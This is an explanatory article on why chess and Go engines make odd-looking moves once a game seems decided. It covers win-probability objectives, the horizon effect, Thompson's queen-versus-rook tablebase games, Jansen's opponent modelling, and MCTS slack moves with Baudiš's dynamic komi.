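# Odd-looking engine moves when a game seems already won or lost

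## What counts as an error when the result seems certain

Game engines are programs that play board games such as chess and Go. The strongest beat every human player, yet many of their moves look like mistakes once a game seems over. An engine far ahead gives away points or pieces it could have kept, and an engine far behind makes threats that its opponent easily answers. Some of these moves are correct for the goal the programmers set, some are arbitrary choices among moves the engine rates equal, and some are errors.

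Two cases from Go show the problem. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White also receives komi, extra points that make up for Black moving first. Komi is often 7.5, and the half point rules out draws.

An engine leads by ten points. It could take two more at the edge of the board, but it adds a seemingly unnecessary stone inside its own area and lets the opponent have the two points. In another game, an engine that is far behind threatens to capture a group. The opponent plays the answer, which any amateur could find, and the engine has gained nothing and used up a threat that might have been useful later. Whether either move is a mistake depends on what the engine maximises and on how one defines a mistake.

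### How an engine chooses a move

Every engine has an objective, an evaluation and a search. The objective is the quantity the engine is meant to maximize. The evaluation estimates that quantity from the position on the board. The search explores possible continuations and uses the evaluations at the end of them to calculate one value for each available move.

Traditional chess programs combine the values by minimax. They value each move by the position reached if both sides then play their best moves up to the limit of the search. A threat with one good answer therefore adds nothing to a move's value, as long as the search is deep enough to reach the answer and what follows.

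Most Go engines since 2006 have used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which values a move by averaging the results of many sampled continuations, called playouts. The search gives more playouts to moves that have done well so far. Early programs ran every playout to the end of the game with largely random moves. Later engines such as Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, stop each playout at a new position and use a neural network, called a value network, to estimate the probability of winning from there. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played, and the search spends most of its effort on the likely ones. With enough playouts, the averages approach the minimax values. With a limited number, playouts in which the opponent answers badly still count, so the search can overrate a threat that is easy to answer.

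### Margin and the chance of winning

The usual objective ignores the margin, which in Go is the number of points by which a player wins or loses. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced David Wu's engine KataGo, defines the reward for the result as the sign of the final score, which is +1 for any win and −1 for any loss. If the probability of winning is p, the expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the move with the highest expected reward is the move with the highest p. KataGo adds a smaller reward for points. Most other Go engines that learn from self-play do not, so a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by forty. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for AlphaGo's weak-looking moves late in its games.

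Maximising the average margin leads to different moves from maximising the chance of winning. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain, while another wins by 40 points a fifth of the time and loses by 5 points otherwise. The risky move has an average margin of +4 points, so an engine that maximises margin plays it and loses four games in five. An earlier paper from the same group, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), warned that rewarding the raw score would weaken an engine in this way, because the search averages over positions and a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one.

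Pasqualini and colleagues then trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board to predict the score difference instead of the winner. It lost fourteen of fifteen games against one of them, a strong amateur, although it had held a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried for a bigger margin when a narrow win was available, and lost the game as a result. This is the behaviour expected from the arithmetic, but the evidence is thin. The engine faced only one human opponent, and it was also weaker than comparable win-maximising networks, so some of the overreaching may have been ordinary weakness.

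A little more arithmetic covers the odd moves themselves. Treat the final margin as uncertain and roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The player wins if the margin ends up above zero, and the probability of that is

P(win) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Only the ratio of the lead to the uncertainty matters. The figures below are invented for illustration.

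| Situation | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, ordinary play | +10 | 5 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Ahead, give up 4 points to settle the board | +6 | 2 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Behind, ordinary play | −10 | 5 | −2 | 2.3% |
| Behind, gamble | −15 | 15 | −1 | 15.9% |

The leader who gives up four points cuts the chance of losing from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 740, but the chance of winning by more than ten points drops from 50% to 2.3%. For the player who is behind, the gamble makes a win nearly seven times as likely, but the average result gets five points worse and the chance of losing by more than twenty points rises from 2.3% to about 37%. Both choices lose points on average but are right if only winning matters.

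Giving up points can also be a mistake. Sacrificing the four points helps only if the standard deviation falls below 3. If it falls only to 4, the chance of winning drops to 93.3% and the move is bad. Likewise, the gamble helps only if it raises the standard deviation above 7.5.

Late in a game, a few points may hardly matter. If a player leads by ten points with a standard deviation of one point, throwing away two points still leaves a lead of eight standard deviations. The chance of losing rises but stays below one in a trillion. An engine that samples a few thousand playouts can't detect the difference, so noise may determine whether it plays the move that keeps the two points or the one that loses them.

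A normal curve is only a rough model here. If the game depends on whether one large group of stones survives, the likely margins form two separate clusters, and the mean may fall between them at a score that will almost never occur. Go involves no chance, so perfect play from any given position would always produce the same margin. The standard deviation therefore measures how much the players may err and how much the engine has failed to work out.

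Long before engines existed, Go players had a word for how this reasoning applies to the losing player. Cauwet and Teytaud (2018), in *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games*, cite the principle of *shobute*, which says that a player who is behind should look for a risky attack, because a 5% chance of ending with more territory is worth more than the certainty of ending with slightly less. Their experiments covered other games, including Guess Who, so the support for the principle in Go comes from reasoning about the goal. They add that the right amount of risk depends on the scoring. In a series where a draw earns half a point, the player who leads may do best to aim for a draw, and the opponent then has to take chances.

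### Two standards of error

Every chess position has a result with perfect play by both sides: a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, count a move as a blunder if it makes that result worse for the player who makes it. Such a move is a result-changing error. Nobody can compute the perfect-play result for most positions, so they studied only positions with at most six pieces, for which an endgame tablebase exists. A tablebase is a database of the perfect-play results for every position with few pieces, built by working backwards from the final positions.

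By this standard, the margin of the win doesn't matter. A player with a won position can give away a rook, or take sixty moves to win when six would do, without making an error, as long as the position stays won.

The standard also treats the winning and losing sides of a decided game differently. A position's value for the player to move is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Under minimax, this is the value of the best available move. If the value is 1, at least one move keeps the win, but others may lead to a draw or a loss. If it is −1, every move loses, so no choice can make the result worse. Anderson and colleagues excluded every position in which the player to move was already lost, because "there are no blunders in losing positions".

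That is correct, but it doesn't much help a player choose among losing moves. Some leave the opponent with a trivial win, while others leave a win that most players would miss. A practical error is a move that lowers the real chance of a good result against the actual opponent, whether the position is won, drawn or lost. Anderson and colleagues mention this as a "softer" notion of blunder, giving the example of two moves that both draw, one of which sets the opponent much harder problems, but they did not use it in their analysis.

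Across 24.6 million positions from three-minute online games, players blundered more often when a larger share of the legal moves were blunders. The pattern among grandmasters in tournament play was similar. A defender in a lost position can use this by aiming for positions where the winning side has many wrong moves and few right ones. Minimax based only on win, draw or loss gives no reason to prefer those positions.

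The two standards can disagree about a single move. A player in a drawn position might choose a move that loses to one very obscure reply and wins against everything else. This move is a result-changing error, but it is also the best practical chance if the opponent will hardly ever find that reply. Against a strong engine, it is a mistake by either standard.

An engine's win probability differs from both the result under perfect play and the real chance of beating a particular opponent. Unlike the perfect-play result, it allows for uncertainty. It differs from the real chance because a value network trained by self-play has learned how games end between players of its own strength. A human opponent may be far more likely to make mistakes, and to make different ones from the engine. A move can therefore maximise the engine's estimate and still be a practical error against that opponent.

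### The kinds of odd move

A *slack move* is a move in which the leading side gives up margin it could have kept. If the move also raises that side's chance of winning, it is a *safety trade*, like the four points given up in the table. The stone that the leading engine added inside its own area could be a safety trade if it protected a group whose capture would have lost the game.

The same stone could be an *arbitrary choice* among moves whose estimated win probabilities are too close for the engine to distinguish. A slack move of this kind gains nothing, but it does no harm provided the win is as safe as the estimate indicates. The same thing happens when the game seems lost, where every move rates close to zero and the engine's choice among them may carry no information.

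A *gamble* is a move by the losing side that risks a heavier defeat for a better chance of winning. Whether it is sound depends on how likely the opponent is to go wrong. If there is almost no chance of that, the move is an *empty threat*: it has an easy correct answer that leaves the player who made it no better off, and possibly worse off. Against a strong opponent, an empty threat is usually a practical error if a tougher defence was available. It is harmless if no other move had any chance either.

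A *real error* is a move that fails by one of the two standards. Real errors also occur in games that seem won. A *settled position* here is one whose result the engine rates as nearly certain, and that rating can be wrong. If the leading engine has missed a danger elsewhere on the board, a careless-looking move may lose the game, even though it looks just like a harmless one.

### What an observer can see

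Someone watching the game can see the stone and count the two lost points, but can't see the engine's estimate behind the move or its ranking of the alternatives. Without those figures, a safety trade, an arbitrary choice and an oversight all look the same. Professional commentators faced this difficulty in 2016, when AlphaGo gave up points while ahead of Lee Sedol. The observer is also a weaker player than the engine, and may miss both the danger that a safety trade removes and the danger that a real error lets in. An observer's failure to see a reason for a move is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

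Counting lost points with a strong program does not remove the difficulty. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to check 200 games between tournament engines and 200 by human professionals, and marked every move that lost more than three points as an error. By that measure, the engines erred on 21.0% of moves and the professionals on 5.0%. The researchers attribute the gap to slack moves by engines that were already winning and to hopeless invasions by engines in lost positions where a professional would have resigned. When they counted only the moves before either side's win probability first passed 90%, the error rate fell to 2.1% for the engines and 4.4% for the professionals.

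The reversal shows that most of the engines' apparent errors came after the result looked decided. It doesn't show which of those moves gave up points for safety, which were arbitrary and which were real errors, because the filter discards all three kinds. Engine games also left the contested range much sooner than human games, so the comparison for later moves is based on fewer engine games. Cerioli and colleagues point out that KataGo may favour engines built like itself, and that certain configurations of stones can systematically mislead neural evaluators.

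Using any engine to judge moves raises a similar problem. Anderson and colleagues note that a chess engine may rate one move above another even though both lead to the same result, under perfect play and in ordinary play. A lower rating therefore does not prove that a move is a mistake.

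## Chess programs from the 1970s to the 1990s: delaying moves and perfect defence

Chess programs of the early 1970s searched a fixed number of moves ahead, scored the final positions mainly by counting material, and combined the scores by minimax. They did not estimate a chance of winning. In bad positions they sometimes threw away pawns and pieces one after another. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, explained this fault and named it the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He gave a fuller account in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

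### The horizon effect

The best programs of the time looked about five half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). Counting the pieces in the middle of an exchange can be badly misleading, so programmers added a second search at the end of each line. This quiescence search usually followed only captures. The main search could therefore find a threat that began with a quiet move, one that captures nothing, while the quiescence search missed it. If a move delayed such a threat past the end of the main search, the program no longer counted the loss.

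In Berliner's main example, a black pawn attacks White's bishop. The bishop can retreat, but Black can then trap it by advancing another pawn. Suppose the program searches three half-moves and uses the customary values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop or knight and 5 for a rook. (The moves are Berliner's and the arithmetic is added here, on the assumption that White gets nothing for the bishop.)

1. White considers retreating the bishop. Black advances the pawn, White makes any move, and the quiescence search finds that Black captures the bishop. The score is −3.
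2. White considers attacking Black's knight with a pawn instead. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black captures the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, and the main search ends. The pawn advance that traps the bishop is a quiet move, so the quiescence search misses it. The score is −1, and the program gives up the pawn.
3. On the next turn the trap is back within the main search, and retreating now scores −4. The program finds that it can take a bishop with its rook, let the knight recapture, and retreat its own bishop on the third half-move. That exchange costs only 2 more points, for a score of −3, so the program gives up the rook.

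| White's choice | Program's score | Material after the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|
| First turn: retreat the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| First turn: give up a pawn, then retreat | −1 | −4 |
| Second turn: retreat the bishop | −4 | −4 |
| Second turn: give up rook for bishop, then retreat | −3 | −6 |

Berliner had watched programs make delaying moves five or six times in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. If White starts a rook ahead, accepting the loss of the bishop leaves White two points up, while the two delaying moves leave White a point down. The delay is therefore a real error and probably changes the result.

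Suppose White faces a forced checkmate and can postpone it by two moves by giving up a rook. By the standard of perfect play the sacrifice is harmless, because White loses either way. It may still be a practical error, because an opponent who misses the mate now has an extra rook. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) mentions several programs that gave up material for no visible reason, only to avoid a mate that their opponents could not possibly have found. The search was right about the mate, but the moves were still bad. Tony Marsland's definition of the horizon effect, which the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, similarly includes delaying moves only when they weaken the position unnecessarily or give up additional material.

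Looking further ahead did not solve the problem. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of the 1960s extended its preferred line by two half-moves to check that the benefit lasted. This exposed the trapped bishop, but the program could still miss threats that took two or more moves to carry out. Berliner proposed using the same rules in both searches, so that the second could not miss a threat found in the first. He also suggested keeping a description of each threat and testing for it in the quiescence search.

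The horizon could also lead a winning program to give up part of its advantage and make the win harder, with no gain in safety. In one of Berliner's positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn close to promotion. If White pushes the pawn at once, Black can give up a knight for it, and White must then force mate with bishop and knight, which is difficult. Two bishop moves first would guarantee a new queen, whatever Black played. A search of three half-moves ends before the pawn promotes in that line, so the program pushes the pawn immediately.

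### The queen-against-rook contests

An endgame tablebase has no search horizon. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who developed the chess program Belle, began building tablebases in the mid-1970s. One covered king and queen against king and rook, an ending of about four million positions that the side with the queen nearly always wins. In those lost positions, every move by the side with the rook loses, so Thompson's program played the one that delayed defeat longest. Later tablebases measure the distance to defeat in several ways.

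Thompson showed the program at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describe how he invited Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day to win with the queen against it. Both tried many times and failed, although every position they reached was a win. Players learn that in this ending the defending king must stay beside the rook to protect it. The program repeatedly separated the two, and the masters could not find the best continuation.

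Thompson also challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne. Jansen dates the match to 1977, while Rubery, in *Mark Rubery Chess*, gives 1978. Browne had the queen in one of the hardest positions, 31 moves from a win against perfect defence. He had two hours of thinking time and 50 moves, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. So he could waste at most 19 moves.

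In the first game Browne made 12 mistakes that together added 23 moves to the win. He stopped after move 45, when he still needed nine more. After a week of preparation he tried again from virtually the same position, rotated on the board. This time his 12 mistakes added 19 moves, and he won the rook on move 50. In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX attributes the win to a repeated zugzwang over the last 16 moves. In zugzwang, a player has to move but would be better off not moving. Jansen thought Browne was perhaps slightly lucky to reach a repeating pattern that led straight to the win. He also doubted that the preparation had helped much, because the two games were similar until move 31.

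Jansen also used a database of the ending to check 24 games between masters and grandmasters. The side with the queen erred on 32% of its moves, delaying its win by an average of 0.72 moves per move. The side with the rook erred on 28%, hastening its defeat by an average of 0.83 moves per move. These errors roughly cancelled out, and the side with the queen won slightly faster than it would have if both sides had played perfectly. Jansen thinks this is probably why players had considered the ending easy. They had learned it against defenders who erred almost as often as they did, which may also explain why the best defence looked wrong to them. He estimated that an average master who erred at the same rate against perfect defence would win within 50 moves only from positions at most 14 moves from a win.

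### Correct play that people cannot follow

When Berliner and Day asked why the program had chosen a move, Thompson could only reply that it was in the table. The table paired positions with moves and contained nothing about plans, threats or risks. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, saw a general danger in this. He and Johnston imagined a similar table controlling a factory, air traffic or air defence. If it took an action as strange as separating the king and rook, the supervisors would have to decide whether to intervene. They couldn't tell a correct action from a malfunction, and the system could only repeat its answer.

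A program that searches ahead can print every line it examined, but nobody can take in a tree of a million positions. Michie and Johnston argued that people can follow a program only if both its calculations and its stored knowledge are on a human scale, a range they called the "human window".

Their remedy was to build programs from the start around concepts that specialists already use. They pointed to expert systems such as the medical program Mycin, which worked from explicit rules and could show a doctor how it had reached a conclusion. They thought that adding an explanation screen to an existing program would not be enough. They accepted that programs built their way might perform less well, and suggested that society might one day refuse to certify systems whose strategies nobody could understand. Danny Kopec looked for understandable rules in chess. According to Jansen, his study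 of how people play king and rook against king and knight aimed to find concise rules for the ending, which would also make programs more compact.

The Toronto games are good evidence that experts may be unable to follow correct play. They are weaker evidence that this is dangerous, because Thompson had solved the ending and the masters therefore had good reason to trust the table. Supervisors of an air-defence system would have no such assurance, so they would be in a worse position, and the chess games can't show how often they would intervene wrongly.

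It is also unclear whether every correct move has an explanation people could use. Jansen took one position from the queen-against-rook ending and charted how the distance to a win changed as he moved the queen to different squares. He found some patterns, but many values looked almost random, and he saw no way to explain them without showing a large part of the search tree. A program restricted to explainable moves would presumably have to give up some of the best ones. Michie and Johnston answered that computers keep getting cheaper while people do not. That justifies spending more on computing, but it doesn't make up for correct moves the program can no longer play.

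### Choosing among losing moves

Thompson's program chose its defence as if the opponent would reply perfectly. But a player can escape from a lost position only if the opponent makes a mistake, either by throwing away the win or by taking so long that the 50-move rule makes the game a draw. Minimax based on the game's result rates all losing moves equally, and ranking them by distance to defeat still assumes perfect replies. Jansen concluded that to save a lost game, a program needs a model of the mistakes its opponent is likely to make. Programmers had already made rough adjustments of this kind. For example, the team behind the chess machine Deep Thought, which included Jansen, made it less likely to exchange pieces because complicated positions gave opponents more chances to go wrong.

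Jansen first worked out when it pays to play an inferior move in the hope of a mistake. In his simplified model the program knows the true value of every position and chooses between its best move and a worse one that costs it an amount c. The opponent errs with probability p, and each error gives the program a gain of d. The program predicts whether the opponent will err after each move, and each prediction is wrong with probability e, which is below one half. The inferior move pays on average if

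d/c > (p + e − 2pe)(1 − p − e + 2pe) / [p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)].

The inferior move is worth playing only when the program predicts that the opponent will err after it but would reply correctly to the best move. The numerator of the fraction is the probability that the program makes both predictions. The denominator is the probability that it makes both and both are right, minus the probability that it makes both and both are wrong. If the predictions are always right, the fraction equals 1, and the sacrifice is worthwhile whenever the program loses less by it than it gains from the opponent's mistake. As the predictions become no more accurate than a coin flip, the fraction grows without limit.

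In Jansen's master games, the players with the queen erred on about a third of their moves, and each error set them back 2.24 moves on average. Putting those figures into the formula gives the following limits.

| Chance that a prediction is wrong | Required ratio d/c | Largest sacrifice that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.2 moves |
| 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 moves |
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.0 move |
| 40% | 5.6 | 0.4 moves |

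Jansen estimated that his own predictions were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. At an error rate of 15%, the defender can justify bringing defeat one move closer, but not two, and at 40% not even one.

Jansen tested the idea in the queen-against-rook ending, with the program playing the rook against people who ranged from good club players to an International Master. To predict their mistakes, he used common rules of thumb, such as giving check or aiming for zugzwang. Some of these rules help only at certain distances from the win, so a player who relies on them tends to go wrong at other distances. In the initial experiments, the program could give up to three moves at a time and did no better than a random choice among the longest defences, which fits the limits in the table. Overall, he reports that his program led people to make larger errors on average than a standard database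 program did.

He presented this as proof that the approach could work in a real game, not as a measure of how much it would help in general. He varied the starting positions to keep players from learning them, and the games soon diverged, so it was difficult to compare players. The program also had perfect knowledge of the ending, which no program has for a full game of chess.

But the model of the opponent may be wrong, and a program that gives up a move in the hope of a mistake loses sooner if the mistake never comes. Jansen's formula includes this risk, and he advised against such sacrifices when the opponent was very strong, very weak or hard to predict. A very strong player makes too few mistakes to justify the sacrifice, and a very weak one will make them anyway.

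*Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (2003) shows how narrow the range can be. It describes a series of imaginary opponents who become more likely to choose good moves as their "competence factor" rises. In one of Jansen's positions, the paper finds that a king move that brings defeat one move closer is the better choice only against opponents with a factor below 2.5, a low level of skill. The program therefore needs to estimate its opponent's skill, and the paper uses Browne's games against Belle to show how to do this from a player's moves. In 2000, Donkers, Uiterwijk and Van den Herik published a search method that, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, includes uncertainty about the opponent in the model itself.

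Jansen also found a way to use an opponent model without the risk of a sacrifice. When two moves delay defeat equally long, the program can play the one it predicts is more likely to cause a mistake, and it loses nothing if the prediction is wrong. These choices do not come up often. In the queen-against-rook ending, the defender usually has only one move that delays defeat the longest when defeat is 7 to 12 moves away, and closer to two when it is 25 to 30 moves away.

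## Monte Carlo Go programs, 2006 to 2015: careless when ahead, hopeless when behind

The early chess programs used minimax, which could not rank moves that all lose. The Go programs that appeared from 2006 onwards nearly always could, because MCTS averages over playouts in which the opponent sometimes makes mistakes. But they often ranked the moves poorly, making threats that any amateur could answer when behind and giving away points when ahead. Baudiš (2011) analysed both behaviours in *MCTS with Information Sharing* and tested a remedy, a fictitious komi, on his open-source program Pachi.

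### Why a playout counts only as a win or a loss

In 1993, Bernd Brügmann's program Gobble chose its moves by random playouts. It built no search tree and played much worse than the conventional programs of its day, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud. Programmers added the tree in 2006. Five years later, the best programs were hard for even professionals to beat on a 9×9 board and could compete with strong amateurs on the full 19×19 board.

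At first, programmers averaged the winning or losing margins of the playouts. According to Baudiš, they soon found it more robust to count 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most Go games are close, so overreaching to maximise the margin could lose the game. Counting wins also limits the influence of any one playout. If a large group dies by accident, the score may swing by 60 points, but the result changes by at most 1.

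Pachi still used the older method in part. The score determined 4% of each playout's value, which slightly favored larger wins and smaller losses. Baudiš found that this made little difference.

### Ahead: differences smaller than the random error

Suppose that a program with a lead of L points wins a fraction

p(L) = 1/(1 + exp(−L))

of its playouts. This curve is an invented example, but its shape is realistic: steep around zero and almost flat at both ends. Suppose also that the program runs n = 1,600 playouts for each of two moves, one that keeps the lead and one that gives up three points. Each average has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column of the table divides the difference between the two moves by the standard error of that difference.

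| Lead before and after | Fall in win probability | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 → 7 | 0.0009 | 1.1 |
| 7 → 4 | 0.017 | 5 |
| 4 → 1 | 0.25 | 22 |
| 1 → −2 | 0.61 | 45 |

With a ten-point lead, a three-point difference between moves changes the win rate by about one standard error. The better move loses an average of 0.07 of its 1,600 playouts and the slack move about 1.5, so the slack move has at least as good a record in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. If there are ten such slack moves, the chance that at least one equals or beats the best move's record is about 93%, so the program's choice is mostly arbitrary.

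Adding playouts helps only slowly. The program would need about 11,500 playouts for each move to separate the two by three standard errors, and about 250 million with a lead of 20 points. Averaging points would avoid this problem. If playout scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a three-point loss comes to 2.8 standard errors at any lead. Counting only wins gave programs the right objective but lost this steady signal.

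The table also shows why the slack moves usually stop in time. Once the lead has shrunk to seven points, losing three more stands out clearly, and a move that would lose the game stands out most. A program can therefore give up most of its lead and still win by half a point.

Real playouts contain many mistakes, which make the results noisier and the curve less steep. If the scale is five times as wide, a lead of 50 points is as safe as a lead of ten in the example. Handicap games, in which the weaker player takes Black and starts with up to nine stones on the board, produce leads of that size. Baudiš values each extra stone at about 14 points, so a program that receives nine stones begins on the flat part of the curve. Baier also listed handicap games among the weaknesses of MCTS in a 2010 thesis.

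Go players disagreed about how often these slack moves lost games. *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (Uberdude, 2016) is a forum discussion about Zen, one of the strongest commercial programs. One participant, lightvector, had only rarely seen a strong program give up enough points to lose a game it was winning at the start of the endgame. Programs tended to defend the territory they needed so thoroughly that even a weak player in a hurry could have held it, and they gave up the rest. In lightvector's experience, these safety trades backfired when the program had already misjudged the position, for example in a complicated race between two groups to capture each other.

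Another participant, the amateur 5-dan macelee, thought the programs were simply bad at endgames. He described Zen taking two handicap stones against the professional Li Yuanqun, leading for most of the game and losing through one silly endgame move. If his account is right, that move was a real error. Bill Spight added that nobody had shown maximising the win rate of playouts to lose fewer endgames than always taking the largest move. All three were judging from games they had seen or played, and none gave a count.

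### Behind: averages that include bad replies

The curve is just as flat when a program is far behind, so its choice among ordinary moves is just as arbitrary. Threats add another problem, because the average includes playouts in which the opponent ignores them.

Suppose that every sensible move wins 2% of the time. The program can also make a threat. In 95% of playouts the opponent answers correctly, and the program then wins 1% of the time. In the other 5% the opponent ignores the threat, and the program wins 60% of the time. The average is

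0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0395,

or almost 4%. Under minimax the threat is worth only 1%, because the opponent will answer it. It is an empty threat worth half as much as a sensible move, yet the program rates it nearly twice as high.

The tree search is supposed to correct this. Let q be the share of playouts with the wrong reply. The average is then 0.01 + 0.59q, and the threat looks better than a sensible move as long as q is above 1.7%. To choose which reply to try next, the basic form of MCTS gives each reply the score

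average result for the opponent + C√(ln t / n),

where t is the number of playouts that have followed the threat, n is the number that have used this reply, and C is a constant. Couëtoux and colleagues explain the two terms as exploitation and exploration: the first favours replies that have done well, and the second favours replies that the program has seldom tried. In the example, the correct reply wins 99% of the time for the opponent and the wrong one 40%. With C = 1 and only these two replies, setting their scores equal gives the following figures.

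| Playouts after the threat | Share with the wrong reply | Average for the threat |
|---|---|---|
| None (playout policy alone) | 5% | 3.95% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 1.0% |

After about 900 playouts the threat drops below the sensible moves. In a real game the correction often comes too late, because a losing program usually has several threats. As soon as the search has refuted one, the next has the highest average. Ten such threats would use up about 9,000 playouts. The search also uses playouts on each of the opponent's many wrong replies.

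Playouts miss long refutations even more often. If the opponent needs five exact moves in a row and the playouts find each one 95% of the time, they play all five in only 77% of playouts. With the same winning chances as before, the threat then has an average win rate of 14%, and its value stays inflated until the tree covers all five moves.

Pachi also chose which moves to explore largely by how well they had done anywhere in earlier playouts, so if the playouts systematically mishandled the correct reply, the search might never try it. Even when the search found the reply, it often switched to a different move that left the same fight unresolved, and the playouts still misjudged it. This was a Monte Carlo version of the horizon effect.

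Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, measured how persistent these errors could be. They built fifteen 9×9 positions that Black should lose because any competent player could keep two White groups alive. In playouts, however, one of the groups often died. If White saves each group in 60% of playouts, both survive in only 36%, so Black appears to be winning.

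Huang and Müller tested leading programs of 2012 and 2013 with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts. Seven programs reported their win probabilities, and most of these rated fewer than half of the positions below 50% for Black. Most ratings fell between 30% and 50%, although the correct value was zero. The open-source program Fuego rated no position below 30%, even with 128,000 playouts. When Huang and Müller made one of the two groups completely safe, the search could often work out the remaining fight. Zen did best by far and solved most of the original positions. Its programmers had described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge, which suggests that better playouts helped more than additional ones.

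Fuego had misjudged a lost position in the same way in a 2010 game against the professional Ping-Chiang Chou. Chou considered the game won by move 12, but Fuego rated its own chances near 50% for another thirty moves. A program doesn't switch to riskier moves when its estimates don't show that it is behind.

### The playouts as a model of the opponent

Jansen had concluded from chess endgames that a program needs a model of its opponent's mistakes to save a lost game. MCTS programs had such a model, though their programmers hadn't designed one, because the search treated mistakes in the playouts as mistakes the opponent might make. Couëtoux and colleagues note that the ideal search would weight each reply by the probability that this opponent would choose it, which would require perfect knowledge of the opponent and an almost unlimited number of playouts.

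Playouts were a poor model of how strong players make mistakes. In Uberdude's thread, lightvector compared a good program's playouts to a middling amateur playing as fast as possible and occasionally clicking on the wrong point. Strong players make simple mistakes more rarely than subtle ones, but in playouts the frequency falls off much more slowly as the mistakes get simpler. A program that needs a big mistake to win therefore finds the simplest blunders in its playouts and chooses moves that would work if its opponent made them. The further behind it is, the bigger the blunder it needs and the easier its threats are to answer.

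He distinguished three ranges, with rough figures for games between equals:

- When playouts gave the program 40% to 50%, it usually did well, and complicated the game a little.
- Between about 30% and 45%, it often played badly, even though good active play might still have won 5% to 20% of such games.
- Below 30%, the real chance was close to zero and the program's choice no longer mattered.

The practical errors occur in the middle range. In several of macelee's games against the program Crazy Stone, he led by only a few points when the program started playing "insane moves", and it ended up losing by more than 100. The size of the loss doesn't affect the result, but a program that is only a few points behind should still try to catch up by ordinary means.

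### Baudiš's diagnosis

Baudiš explained both habits the same way. In positions with an extreme advantage or disadvantage, nearly all playouts have the same result, so the differences between moves are hard to distinguish from random variation. A useful move then rates only slightly above one that does nothing.

He contrasted this with how strong people play. A strong player who gives a large handicap starts far behind, plays patiently, and catches up gradually as the weaker player makes mistakes. In an even game, a strong player who falls behind sets up complications that are hard to read. The program instead chooses the move with the highest win rate. Ideally this would be a sophisticated trap, but in practice it tends to be the move that the playouts misjudge most, which the opponent easily refutes.

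When ahead, strong players first strengthen their position, close the last openings for an attack and avoid sequences with an unclear result, then enlarge their lead if they can. An MCTS program that is ahead makes moves that do little for the safety of its stones, and it carelessly enters dangerous sequences. This judgment is harsher than that of lightvector, who thought much of the strange play did make the win safer. Both can be right about different moves, because the program will remove a danger large enough to show up in its playouts but may play into one that the playouts miss.

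### Dynamic komi

Dynamic komi moves the program back to the steep part of the curve. Before the program records a playout as a win or a loss, it adds fictitious points to one side's score. The real score of the game doesn't change. Komi is positive here when the program gives the points to its opponent, and negative when it gives them to itself.

In the earlier example, a positive komi of ten makes a ten-point lead count as an even game. Giving up three points then lowers the win rate from 50% to 5%, a fall of about 33 standard errors, compared with one without the komi.

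The fictitious points make a losing program less likely to play an empty threat. Suppose that with a negative komi the sensible moves win 47% of playouts, while the threat wins 40% if the opponent answers it and 95% if the opponent ignores it. If the opponent ignores it in 5% of playouts, the threat wins 43% on average, so the program chooses a sensible move. The opponent's blunder still raises the threat's average, but it no longer accounts for nearly all of the threat's wins.

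Baudiš tried three rules for setting the komi.

**The linear rule** applies to handicap games. If Black has N handicap stones, the komi at move m is

komi = 7N(1 − m/200),

and zero after move 200. With six stones, the program gives White 42 points at the start and 21 after a hundred moves. If the program plays White, it gives itself the points. Seven points is about half the value of a handicap stone, but any figure from 4 to 14 worked almost equally well.

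**The score-based rule** sets the komi so that the average playout ends in a tie. After the first 20 moves, it adds to the current komi the average score of recent playouts, multiplied by a rate that falls as the board fills up:

rate = 1/(1 + exp(20(f − 0.75))),

where f is the occupied fraction of the board. (Baudiš prints a plus sign before the 0.75, but that would keep the rate near zero all game, contrary to his description.) If the program leads by 12 points on average when the board is half full, the rule adds almost all 12 to the komi. When the board is 90% full, it adds about half a point.

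**The value-based rule** uses the win rate instead of the score. The program lowers the komi by one point if it wins fewer than 45% of its playouts, raises it by one point if it wins more than 50%, and otherwise leaves it alone. A program that is winning easily therefore keeps giving away fictitious points until its win rate drops to 50% or slightly below. The program adjusts the komi several times while searching for a single move, which worked much better than adjusting it once per move.

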